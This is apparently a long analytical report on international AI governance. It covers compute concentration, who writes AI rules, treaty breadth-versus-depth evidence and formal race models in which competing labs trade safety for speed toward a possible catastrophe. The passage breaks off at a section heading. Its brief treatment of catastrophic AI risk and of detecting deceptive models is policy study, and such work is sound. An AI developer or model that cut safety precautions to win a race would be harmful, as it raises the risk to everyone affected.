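# Broad Participation and Leadership by a Few in International AI Governance, and Whether Europe Can Combine Them

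## Who sets the rules for AI, and who builds the most capable systems?

International AI governance consists of the laws, treaties, technical standards and voluntary promises through which governments, international organisations and companies try to steer the development and use of artificial intelligence. People in Nairobi can use a model from California on the day it comes out. But a small number of states and firms hold the ability to build the most capable systems and the power to write binding rules for them, while almost every country feels the effects. Some people see this concentration as a defect that wider participation would fix. Others think agreement among the few is the quickest way to get anything done. The European Union matters to this argument because it writes some of the strictest rules but builds very few of the leading models.

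### What a frontier model is, and who makes one

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, summarise a contract or help plan an experiment. A model contains a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, computers run the model on large amounts of text, images and other data, adjusting the parameters after each batch to improve the output. The number of calculations grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of data, so doubling both roughly quadruples it. The processing power used for training is called compute and comes mostly from specialised chips. Running the finished model for users takes additional compute.

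According to Our World in Data, which draws on a database from the research nonprofit Epoch AI, the number of calculations used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. The highest estimate is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ calculations, for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip, performs about 10¹⁵ calculations a second at its peak and perhaps 40% of that in practice. At the practical rate, one H100 would need about 75,000 years to train GPT-6 Astra, and 100,000 of them would need about nine months.

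Few organisations can pay to build the most capable AI systems, and the price is rising. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projected that, if growth continued, the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 would contain two million chips, cost $200 billion in hardware and draw nine gigawatts of power, roughly the output of nine large nuclear reactors. It also found that companies' share of AI supercomputer performance had grown rapidly while the share held by governments and universities shrank. States, which once owned many of the leading machines, now mostly regulate, subsidise or buy from the companies that own them.

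The seven models with the highest training compute estimates all come from four American developers: OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google. About half of the notable models, including many of the newest leading ones, have no estimate, which probably explains the absence of Anthropic, another American frontier developer. When companies publish nothing, Epoch relies on indirect evidence such as the hardware used and how long it ran, according to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*. Other counts show a similar pattern. Poleg, in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, added up the estimates by country and found that the United States and China account for nearly all the training compute in the frontier models he selected. Only one of 64 top large language models is European, according to The Straits Times' *Where is Europe's AI boom?* (2026). *The AI race* (Batista Cabanas and Heinz, 2026) counts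 40 American foundation models, 15 Chinese and three European. These last two tallies use different lists of models, so their proportions are more useful than their totals.

### Where the world's AI chips are

Outsiders can measure chips better than most other parts of AI, because chips are physical goods that pass through customs. EPIC's *AI Competitiveness Tracker* (2026), a comparison by the European Policy Innovation Council with data from late November 2026, divides the world's AI chip compute like this:

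| Place | Share of world AI chip compute, 2026 |
|---|---|
| United States | 72% |
| China | 9.9% |
| European Union (27 states) | 5.1% |
| Japan | 1.6% |
| United Kingdom | 1.2% |
| South Korea | 0.4% |
| Singapore | 0.2% |
| Rest of the world | 9.6% |

The American total is about fourteen times the European one. Per person the ratio is nineteen to one.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports almost the same split for all AI compute since 2022, with 72% ending up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. Nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, a late step in their manufacture, and the report uses customs records to help trace where they go next. The American share is still growing and reached 78% of newly acquired compute in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report on Epoch's figures (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成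 加速拉大與中國差距*).

These are shares of computing performance, although EPIC's chart uses the word "chips". The difference matters for China, which has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number but, as 何 reports, relies more on weaker ones, partly because of American export controls. Smuggling makes the Chinese figure even less certain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents (a unit that expresses the computing performance of other chips in H100s) into China through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in the country.

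A larger omission is that a chip's location does not show who owns it or who uses it, and the two may differ. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But according to its *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026), most frontier developers train and run their models on chips that belong to someone else. A data centre in an EU country may belong to an American cloud company and serve a third firm's customers in Brazil. Nvidia uses the term "sovereign AI" for purchases that governments outside the United States support in their national interest. Such projects made up around 15% of its AI sales in 2025, but Epoch AI finds that even here, companies rather than states seem to own most of them.

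The same gap between territory and ownership exists throughout the rest of the supply chain. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) divided that chain into 137 elements and recorded which countries hold a position in each. Swiss companies have links to nine positions, while Switzerland's territory hosts one. Vietnamese companies have links to one, while Vietnam's territory hosts four. Liu and Turobov caution that neither kind of link is enough to establish that the government is in control. Governments also have other means of influence. The US government does not own the chips in American data centres, but its export rules determine which chips foreigners may buy.

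### Who writes the rules

National governments make most of the binding law on AI, and their approaches diverge. *State of AI Governance, 2025* (2026), from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, describes the Trump administration rolling back most Biden-era safety rules in favour of infrastructure. It also concludes that every major power "chose innovation over accountability" in 2025. That is harsher than the European Union's record suggests, since its AI Act binds companies across 27 countries.

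Many agreements between states are small-group agreements, which the literature also calls minilateral arrangements or clubs. The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, has issued a voluntary code of conduct, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy market economies, adopted AI principles in 2019. In a universal forum, every state may take part on formally equal terms. The main example is the United Nations, with its General Assembly resolutions on AI and its newer Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

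Companies also make rules by publishing safety policies, setting terms of use and sending engineers to the bodies that write technical standards. Four of those bodies had together issued 117 AI standards by mid-2024. Researchers disagree about how much this private rule-making matters. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, argue that firms such as Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Baidu set de facto standards that other countries have to accept. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, concluded that states still decide the agenda and wording of international commitments on AI, and how to carry them out. These findings can both be right, because nearly all the commitments Natorski studied are non-binding, and governments can fully control the text of such a commitment even if it changes little about what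 companies do.

How many states take part in this diplomacy? The best-known answer comes from the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of an expert advisory body to the Secretary-General. Its members picked seven prominent initiatives from outside the UN:

- the OECD and G20 principles of 2019
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention
- a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
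- a G7 ministers' statement (2023)
- the declarations from the Bletchley (2023) and Seoul (2024) summits on AI safety

Seven countries had joined all of them, and 118 had joined none. Those 118 included 48 of the 54 states in the UN's African group, 44 of 54 in Asia and the Pacific, and 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean. All 29 states in the group of Western European and other states had joined at least one.

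People still repeat that count, so its limits matter. The seven countries included in all seven initiatives are the members of the G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States). Because the sample included a G7 statement, no other country could have been in all seven. The sample also left out regional initiatives, UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions of 2024. If it had included the UN texts, hardly any state would have been missing. The figure of 118 is therefore good evidence that most countries were outside the processes that richer states initiated, but not that they were outside every process.

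It also describes the situation in 2024. Since then, the Global Dialogue has given every UN member a standing forum for discussing AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that national strategies are now spreading fastest among countries that had no formal AI policy five years earlier. But some of these policies have little force. Okolo and Raji counted thirteen African countries with a strategy or draft policy by July 2025, all of it soft law, meaning guidance that no court enforces. They describe the African Union's 2024 continental strategy as non-binding too. Still, a government that has worked out what it wants from AI can do more with a seat in international talks than one that has not.

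### What "inclusive" and "leading" can mean

Governance can be inclusive in membership, voice, or benefits. It is inclusive in membership when many countries belong to a body or sign its texts, and in voice when those countries have real influence on the agenda and the wording. It is inclusive in benefits when they get a share of what AI or an agreement about it yields: access to compute, training for officials and engineers, money, or systems that work in their languages.

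The AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 had a wider membership than most of its predecessors and gave a somewhat wider range of members a voice. The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, reports in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) that India, the African Union and others from the "Global Majority", roughly the countries outside the rich West, took an active part in shaping the outcome. But it also judges that a small number of countries still dominate agenda-setting and that over 100 have no meaningful voice in AI governance.

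The benefits of AI follow yet another pattern. According to the United Nations advisory body, none of the world's top 100 computing clusters able to train large models was in a developing country in 2024. Giving those countries more seats at the UN would not have changed that. The body treated "common benefits" as a separate aim, with its own proposals for a global fund and for a network to share expertise, compute and data. A country can also benefit from AI without having a say in it, as when its people use an American chatbot every day but it has no influence over how the company trains it. UNCTAD's *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's trade and development agency, describes most developing countries as having a large stake in AI's future but limited influence over its direction.

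"Leading" is equally ambiguous. Regulatory leadership means writing rules that companies or governments elsewhere follow. The usual example is the Brussels effect, the spread of EU rules beyond the Union's borders because companies apply them more widely or other governments copy them. Technological leadership means being among the best at building frontier models, supplying what they need, or putting AI to use, and a country may do one of these well without the others. Batista Cabanas and Heinz are referring chiefly to building models and funding that work when they write that the EU is losing the AI race on nearly every key metric except regulation. In EPIC's comparison, everyday use of generative AI in the EU is 109% of the American level, although the EU has at most 9% as many large-scale models per person. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that chip manufacturers need, and its success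 helped push Dutch machinery output in September 2026 to 43% above its level a year earlier, The Straits Times reports. Writers often call the EU, like India or Brazil, a middle power, meaning a state or bloc with economic or diplomatic weight that does not host the leading frontier developers.

### What wider participation is supposed to cost

The case for including more countries rests partly on legitimacy, which can mean either that the people affected by a rule-maker accept its authority, which a survey could in principle measure, or that the rule-maker meets some stated moral standard. IISD's *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Makes Proposals to Govern AI for Humanity* quotes the UN press release on the 2024 report, which appealed to a moral standard in warning that AI's effects "risk being imposed on most people without their having any say". The advisory body also made the practical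 argument that rules covering only some countries invite a race to the bottom on safety and rights, and that incidents that cross jurisdictions are hard to detect or handle without the countries concerned.

The opposing argument is that greater breadth reduces an agreement's depth. Breadth is the number of countries that take part, and depth is how far the agreement makes them do what they would not have done anyway. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, expect the deepest cooperation among like-minded allies, and write that mechanisms with a broader range of countries "will be constrained by narrower common ground". Together, the two positions imply a trade-off in which more participants add legitimacy and coverage but reduce speed and depth. This is an empirical claim, and each half of it could be wrong, though diplomats and scholars often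 treat it as obvious.

The drawback attributed to broad participation may come from disagreement rather than from the number of participants. Kerry and colleagues' own example is the United States and China, which backed each other's General Assembly resolutions on AI but whose direct cooperation has been "tentative and narrow", even though it involves only two countries. If two rivals cannot cooperate deeply, while several dozen states with similar interests sometimes can, then who joins matters more than how many join.

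What an international body gains from broad participation depends on the kind of inclusion it offers. A government that signs a text it had no part in writing makes the agreement broader, but it is much less certain that the government will defend the text at home or spend money on enforcing it.

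## Does an agreement with more members have to be weaker?

Political scientists were arguing about whether broader agreements have to be shallower long before governments began negotiating about AI. Too few binding AI agreements exist to test this supposed trade-off, so both the theory and the evidence come from older fields, mainly trade and pollution.

### How reluctant members can hold back the rest

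Many international organisations begin with a few members and admit others later. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) argued in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* that founders may do this to get stronger rules. States that care little about a problem will push for weak rules, so the founders benefit from keeping those states out until they are ready to accept stronger ones.

Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, disputes that agreements with more members have to be weaker, but illustrates the reasoning behind that view with an example. Eleven states share a body of water, and all of them pollute it. State 1 wants the strictest limit on pollution, state 2 the next strictest, and so on up to state 11. The members of an agreement vote on a single limit for all of them. Under majority rule, the limit that the middle member prefers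 can beat any other proposal, so if all eleven states join, they will adopt the limit state 6 wants. If only states 1 to 5 join, they will adopt the much stricter limit state 3 wants. Requiring consensus weakens the eleven-member agreement further, because state 11 can veto any limit stricter than the one it prefers.

The same three authors had earlier given a real example, the Mediterranean Plan against marine pollution. They wrote that the plan achieved consensus by dropping every meaningful restriction on dumping and providing no enforcement, and pollution kept rising (quoted in Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, 2013, *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*).

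The voting example does not prove that a small agreement is better, though. Five states get a strict limit, but the other six go on polluting as before. Which arrangement leaves the water cleaner depends on how much the five cut and how much the six would have cut if they had joined.

### What changes when each member has its own limit

Gilligan replies that this conclusion assumes every member must adopt the same policy, though people rarely say so. Suppose two states have agreed to pollute very little and a third is much less keen. The third can join without the first two polluting more, because it gains nothing from their pollution and wants a generous limit only for itself. If the treaty sets that limit slightly below what the third state pollutes now, all three are better off.

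He built a mathematical model to find out whether this still holds when states bargain selfishly and may cheat. Each state chooses how much to pollute, x. Left alone it would choose a level z, and it would like every other state to choose zero. For state 1 in a group of n states, the payoff is

U₁ = −(x₁ − z₁)² − (x₂² + x₃² + … + xₙ²)

The first part is what state 1 loses by moving away from the level it prefers for itself, and the second is the harm to it from other states' pollution. Because of the squares, a state loses almost nothing from a small cut in its own pollution, while its neighbours gain a good deal. But without a treaty each state pollutes at z, since cutting alone would only hurt it.

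Each round of bargaining starts with a randomly chosen state, which lists the states it wants to invite to a treaty and sets a separate pollution limit for each. If all of them accept, the treaty takes effect. If any of them refuses, nobody cuts pollution in that round, and a new round begins with another random draw. Once a treaty is in force, the other members punish a state that exceeds its limit by returning to their old pollution levels for a fixed time.

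The proposer therefore asks each invited state for as much as two constraints allow. The state must do at least as well by signing as by waiting for the next round, and at least as well by complying as by cheating and taking the punishment.

The proposer loses nothing by inviting a state that hardly wants to cut, since it can always set that state's limit at its present level of pollution. If the state cuts any further, the other members benefit. They then get more than they needed in order to sign, so the proposer can tighten their limits a little. Each of those cuts benefits the rest and leaves room for further tightening. Gilligan proves that adding a member never loosens the limits of the other invited states and can tighten them. The proposer may loosen its own limit, but not by enough to cancel the gain.

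He works through a case with five states. If left alone, four would pollute at level 1 and the fifth, the reluctant one, at level 2.

| Arrangement | Proposer | Each of the three other states that prefer 1 | Reluctant state | Total pollution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Treaty without the reluctant state | 0.47 | 0.33 | 2 | 3.47 |
| Treaty with all five | 0.51 | 0.11 | 1.34 | 2.18 |

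Leaving out the reluctant state raises total pollution by more than half. That state pollutes more, and so do the three cleaner states, which have less reason to cut when it does nothing in return.

However, the heaviest polluter cuts by a third while three cleaner states cut by 89%, a deal that voters in the cleaner states might well refuse. The heaviest polluter would also prefer to stay outside and benefit from the others' cuts without making any. It signs only because Gilligan assumes that a refusal by any invited state stops the whole treaty. Real treaties usually come into force once a certain number of states have ratified them, so a state can often free-ride (benefit without contributing). Gilligan acknowledges this limitation. His result concerns how much a treaty can require of states that take part, and doesn't show that they will do so.

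Some agreements do need a single policy, and his examples are European. The members of the European Community, the EU's forerunner, adopted one external tariff, and some of them had to raise duties to do so. Countries that share a currency have one money supply. Before the euro, governments discussed letting a "hard core" go first, and they set entry conditions that may have served to keep others out. The Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, by contrast, let each country have its own level of pollution. It took effect in 1989 with 29 states and the European Community, which together accounted for 82% of world consumption of those chemicals.

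### A worked example with safety efforts

A simpler calculation shows that whether a larger agreement is weaker depends heavily on the kind of problem. Suppose five states would accept safety efforts of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 units, and that states outside the agreement make no effort. If all members must make the same effort and decide on it by consensus, the agreed level is whatever the least willing member accepts.

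| Agreement | Effort of each member | Total effort | Lowest effort anywhere | Highest effort anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five, one common level | 2 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Four most willing, one common level | 4 | 16 | 0 | 4 |
| Three most willing, one common level | 6 | 18 | 0 | 6 |
| Two most willing, one common level | 8 | 16 | 0 | 8 |
| All five, each at its own level | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 30 | 2 | 10 |

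A small group can produce more total effort than a large one when all members must commit to the same level. Each new member adds a contributor but lowers the shared level, so the total peaks at 18, when the two least willing states stay out. If each state can set its own level, the total is 30 with every state included, and excluding any of them reduces it.

The ranking changes in a weakest-link problem, where everyone's safety depends on the least careful participant. For example, a dangerous pathogen that escapes from one laboratory can harm everyone. The group of three, which did well on total effort, now provides a safety level of zero. The treaty that holds all five states to 2 provides a level of 2. If each state chose its own level, safety would still be 2, and the other four states would put in an extra 20 units of effort for no gain. They would do better to use some of that effort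 to raise the least willing state from 2 to 4, which would double everyone's safety.

Some problems also depend on the highest single effort. Once someone finds and publishes a method for detecting deception in AI models, everyone can use it. Here the most willing state can achieve 10 on its own, and an agreement that held everyone to a common level of 2 would be worse than no agreement.

The assumption that outsiders do nothing is pessimistic, and it affects the result. If the two least willing states would have made an effort of 2 without any treaty, signing them up at that level broadens the agreement without making the world safer.

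### What the treaty record shows

Bernauer and colleagues tested the trade-off on 211 global environmental treaties and protocols that were open to every country. By 2006, between 1 and 180 states had ratified each one. They recorded whether each text contained certain features, then estimated how each feature was related to the number of ratifications, holding constant the other features, the subject matter and how long the treaty had been open.

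| Feature of the treaty | Difference in ratifications |
|---|---|
| Specific numerical targets | −30% |
| Monitoring | +6% (not statistically significant) |
| Enforcement | +6% (not statistically significant) |
| Dispute settlement | +29% |
| Financial or technical assistance for any member | +79% |
| Assistance for developing countries | +648% |
| Its own secretariat | −34% |

Specific targets seem to deter states from joining a treaty, as the classic argument predicts. But the other features that make a treaty demanding did not deter them, and help with the costs attracted members. Bernauer and colleagues conclude that negotiators do not necessarily have to weaken a treaty to get more countries to join. The Montreal Protocol combined numerical targets, monitoring and enforcement with money for developing countries, and 164 states had ratified it.

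The finding on monitoring and enforcement needs care because the data show only whether an agreement has such clauses, so a duty to submit an annual report counts the same as a right to inspect factories. As Bernauer and colleagues point out, many of the clauses may have been too weak to deter any state from joining. It would be rash to infer that states would be as willing to join an agreement that let foreign inspectors into their data centres.

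The 648% increase, or about seven and a half times as many ratifications, is too large to attribute to aid alone. Among nine well-known treaties that the study lists separately, the five that offered assistance to developing countries each had at least 109 ratifications, and the other four had 59 or fewer. The five include the UN conventions on climate change and desertification, whose negotiators wanted poor countries to join from the outset and probably offered assistance for that reason. Aid very likely increases ratifications, but how much is uncertain.

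Ratifications also measure only breadth, since a country may ratify a treaty and carry on as before. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* (Bearce, Chernoff and Eldredge, 2021) comes closer to measuring depth by looking at what members did under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which took effect in 1948, and the World Trade Organization (WTO), which replaced it in 1995. Both were meant to increase trade, so the paper measures depth by how much more two countries traded when both were members. Its main data are about 681,000 observations of imports between pairs of countries from 1948 to 2012, and its estimates adjust for lasting features of each pair and for each country's circumstances in each year.

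The GATT was most effective when it was smallest. When it had ten members, joint membership was associated with roughly 20% more trade. By around 1964, when it had about 60, the effect was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The WTO began with 98 members and a larger effect, but the effect had disappeared by 2005, when it had about 148. Bearce and Eldredge kept the main conclusion in the published version.

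They explain this by the practice of consensus. Any member could block new rules, so the organisation could not agree to prohibit the other trade barriers that governments used to replace tariffs. Under the GATT, a country that lost a dispute could even block the ruling against it.

This is the best evidence for a trade-off, but it has weaknesses. Membership grew in most years, so anything else that gradually made membership less valuable would look much the same in the data. The result also depends partly on the method. With a technique that keeps pairs of countries that don't trade with each other, the GATT had no significant positive effect at any size, so there was no trade-off, although the WTO's effect still declined.

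The study's own history of the GATT and the WTO suggests that the number of members does not by itself determine how strong an agreement can be. The WTO of 1995 had almost ten times as many members as the GATT of 1948 and a larger effect on trade. The United States and the European Community had forced through the negotiations that created it, partly by "raw use of power", a phrase the study takes from an earlier scholar. Founding members can weaken an agreement as well as reluctant latecomers. The United States blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals court, and by December 2019 the court had only one judge left and could not hear cases. Goldstein and Sykes, a political scientist and a legal scholar at Stanford, trace the loss of American support for the WTO to its reliance on consensus, its requirement that members accept a whole package of rules, and its assertive appeals judges. They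 regard the original GATT as more flexible.

That fits Gilligan's account better than it may seem. He cites the founding of the GATT as a case where nobody tried to keep out protectionist countries. Bearce and colleagues accept that the GATT began as both the broadest and the deepest trade regime of its time. Countries could keep different tariffs. The difficulties came later, over matters that needed a common decision, such as new rules and how to handle disputes.

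The order in which states make agreements also affects how deep those agreements are. In *The Breadth–Depth Trade-Off and Varieties of Preferential Trade Agreements*, Chacha and Nussipov (2022) examined 234 trade agreements and found that larger groups made shallower deals when several countries were negotiating together for the first time. Follow-up agreements showed no such pattern, which they attribute to what the members had learned from the first one. The pattern was also absent when a regional bloc negotiated with an outside country, as the EU does on trade, because the bloc's institutions had already narrowed the differences among its members and the talks resembled a deal between two parties. So a shallow first agreement on AI need not stay shallow, and much depends on how much governments have settled among themselves before the wider talks begin.

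### Treaties that nobody wrote

All of these studies look only at treaties that exist. Governments consider who will sign when they choose which problems to negotiate about, whom to invite and what to put in the text. If negotiators expect strict inspections to drive away a hundred countries, they may leave inspections out. The data then doesn't include the treaty that would have had strict inspections and few members, so strict inspections seem not to reduce membership.

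Bernauer and colleagues concede that there may be a trade-off while governments set the agenda and bargain, and that they have probably underestimated how much specific obligations deter states. But they argue that if bargaining had removed everything states disliked, nearly all treaties would have attracted similar numbers of states, and they did not. They also got similar results for rich and poor countries, large and small ones, and democracies and autocracies. These checks make it unlikely that bargaining explains everything, but they cannot show what would have happened to a stricter treaty.

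Governments also choose a treaty's features as a package. *The politics of trade agreement design* (Baccini, Dür and Elsig, 2015) found that deeper trade agreements also contain more flexibility. A government may accept a demanding rule because the text has an escape clause, so a researcher who compares treaties only by how demanding they are will misjudge what made states join. Measuring the effect of membership properly would require assigning treaties to groups of countries at random, which nobody can do.

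More members can make an agreement weaker, especially when they want different things and each can veto a common rule. But neither the theory nor the record supports the general claim that an agreement with more members has to be weaker.

### Where AI fits

Whether an AI agreement is more like a shared currency, a pollution treaty or a quarantine depends on its subject. *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* summarises a primer on collective action, which notes that how hard it is to cooperate may depend on whether one actor or several together determine the outcome.

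Some AI agreements need a common policy because their purpose is to get countries to do the same thing. Governments need a shared format to compare reports of AI accidents, and a regulator in Brazil needs the same test method as Japan to rely on a safety test carried out there. A reluctant member does less damage here than in the vote on pollution, because members are choosing a format rather than deciding how much to do. They may disagree about whose format to use, but each additional user makes it more valuable to the rest.

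Safety testing is different because some states want to require more of it than others. One country could technically demand twelve tests and another three, but competition creates pressure for a common level. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes institutions that favour stronger safeguards but fear losing an advantage to others that move faster. A government whose companies compete with those of the laxest member will be reluctant to grant that member the generous limit it would get in Gilligan's treaty. If the government insists on equal treatment, the trade-off returns for political reasons.

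Competition also undermines one of Gilligan's assumptions. In his model, countries outside the treaty pollute exactly as much after it as before, though he notes that with other payoff formulas they might pollute more when members cut back. A country racing to build frontier models could easily respond that way. If the leaders pause for more testing, a rival outside the agreement has a better chance of overtaking them and so more reason to hurry. Leaving out a capable country then does more harm than in Gilligan's example, and staying out becomes more tempting.

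Different levels of contribution are much easier to accept when countries contribute money or knowledge. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes an international project for AI safety research, on the grounds that safety is a public good and may be underfunded. The project would publish its safety findings and give states a reason to join by letting members own or cheaply license any commercially valuable by-products. One country could provide a billion dollars and another three engineers. The small contributor would not hold back the large one unless every member had a veto over the budget.

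Different levels of commitment might work even between rivals. Mattoo, Ruta and Staiger (2026), in *Geopolitics and Shallow Integration*, use a formal model to show that the GATT's approach can remain efficient under great-power rivalry. The GATT fixes tariffs by treaty but leaves domestic policy flexible. By analogy, the United States and China could accept binding rules on a short list of dangerous AI practices and regulate everything else as they choose. The analogy is imperfect because any importer can see a tariff, but few people outside a company can see how it trains a model.

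The clearest weakest-link problems involve capabilities that can do harm far from where they were developed. If one developer publishes the parameters of a model that gives real help in making biological weapons, anyone can download it, and every other developer's precautions do little to prevent its misuse. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) presents this as perhaps the best argument for involving more countries, since bad actors "can shift or mask their location". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds that countries can coordinate without identical regulation, but they need to address the gaps that cross-border development and use create. For a weakest-link problem, that means countries must share a minimum level of regulation but may differ above it.

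Few real cases fit the table of safety efforts exactly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five developers each run an independent risk of causing a disaster, 1% for four of them and 20% for the fifth. The chance that at least one causes a disaster is about 23%. If the four careful developers eliminate their risk entirely, it falls to 20%. If the careless one only halves its risk, it falls to about 13.5%. Safety work by the careful developers still helps, but the same work does far more good where the risk is greatest.

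Solving a weakest-link problem may require only some countries. Gilligan limits his model to the states that matter for the problem, and remarks that a treaty to clean up the Black Sea needs only the countries on its shores. For the training of frontier models, few countries matter at present, because most of the world's AI compute is in the United States and China. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) makes a similar distinction, proposing one summit track on the safety of advanced AI, mainly for countries able to develop it, and another with broader participation on its public benefits. But verification involves more countries than training does. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that checking compliance will probably require international cooperation because the supply chain for AI hardware is global. A country that trains no frontier models may still make or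 handle the equipment that inspectors need to trace. And once a dangerous model is available for download, every country with a computer that can run it matters for the problem.

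## Is it enough for the leading AI countries and companies to agree among themselves?

Only a few countries and companies build frontier models, so an agreement among them could cover most frontier AI activity. *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, which Adan wrote for the research organisation GovAI before the UK's AI Safety Summit of November 2023, gives three reasons why governments might prefer a small group. It can reach consensus faster, it contains the countries where most of the risk arises, and its rules can spread to other countries later. Adan argues, however, that rich countries underrate the case for including poorer ones from the start. She uses "inclusion" to mean a seat and a voice in the talks, rather than a share of the benefits.

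### Faster agreement, and two treaties that failed

Adan grants that every additional party brings its own interests, which can prolong a negotiation or derail it. But she argues that countries that help to shape an agreement are more likely to stay committed to it, while a text written without them may contain things they cannot accept later. A poor country, for instance, may see an agreement that is mainly about stopping the spread of dangerous technology as a plan to hold back its own development.

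She cites the Multilateral Agreement on Investment and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, which "seemingly faltered" because exclusion had caused mistrust. But in both cases the decisive opposition came from inside the group.

OECD members began negotiating the investment agreement, which would have protected foreign investors and let them bring claims against governments, in 1995. Most developing countries had no part in the drafting, although the OECD hoped they would sign later. The members themselves could not agree. France and Canada wanted exemptions for films and other cultural products, governments differed over labour and environmental standards, and the Europeans objected to an American law that penalised foreign firms for some dealings with Cuba. Opposition within the member countries grew after campaigners published a leaked draft in 1997. France withdrew in October 1998,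 and the talks ended that December.

The negotiators of the anti-counterfeiting agreement included the United States, the European Union and Japan, as well as Mexico and Morocco. China and India, which were not in the talks, criticised the agreement at the WTO. But the European Parliament stopped it, by 478 votes to 39 in July 2012, after large protests in European cities against secret negotiations and possible limits on internet freedom. The agreement needed six ratifications to take effect, but only Japan has ratified it.

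Excluded countries had reason to distrust both texts, and their objections may have helped the campaigners. But most of the damage came from excluding citizens and legislatures in the negotiating countries. The investment agreement also shows that small groups don't necessarily move quickly, since about thirty mostly rich market economies negotiated for three years without concluding it.

### Why fewer competitors might take more care

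Focusing on the leading AI countries and companies has practical advantages. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) argues that governments can keep track of a few large firms without much new capacity, and that the most dangerous new capabilities will probably appear in those firms first. Smaller developers may then copy the leaders' safety practices.

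There is also a mathematical argument that the number of competitors affects how careful each one is. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first truly powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

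Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s × e, so the gain from the cut is εse/µ. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which have a probability of 1/n, so the cost is ε/n. When gain and cost are equal, no team wants to change its safety level, and

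s = µ/(en)

The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. Extra teams increase the danger because a team in a crowded race will probably lose anyway, so it risks less by being careless.

Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table shows the results for a fierce race (µ = 1, e = 1) and a milder one (µ = 5, e = 0.5), in which skill matters more than cutting corners and the teams dislike each other less.

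| What each team knows | Risk of disaster in a fierce race: 2 teams | Fierce race: 5 teams | Milder race: 2 teams | Milder race: 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% | 3% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 10% | 22% |

More teams usually mean more danger, but the middle row contains an exception. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the risks, but in a milder race with five teams, a weak team is unlikely to win.

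Newer models support the main result, with qualifications. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build AGI, meaning AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. In the model, spreading the same total resources over more firms shifts them from safety to speed. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, because a rival's disaster would hit them anyway. But some extra competitors, such as a government-sponsored project that put safety first, could encourage private firms to be more cautious, according to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*.

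Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives illustrative numbers for the value of an agreement. In his example, three labs race from automating AI engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field, which takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. A common limit on the share of compute each lab spends on making its models more capable would lengthen this to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4%. If only one lab slows down, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the benefit is much smaller. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% as assumptions from a scenario by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, so his result shows how much a common rule could achieve if the danger is that great, not that it is.

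All these models are about the number of developers. Giving Kenya or Chile a vote on safety rules would not add a developer to the race, unless those countries made help with building frontier models a condition of signing. So the models support having few frontier developers and binding all of them to the same rule, but they don't support keeping other countries out of the negotiations.

### Whether a few rivals can restrain themselves

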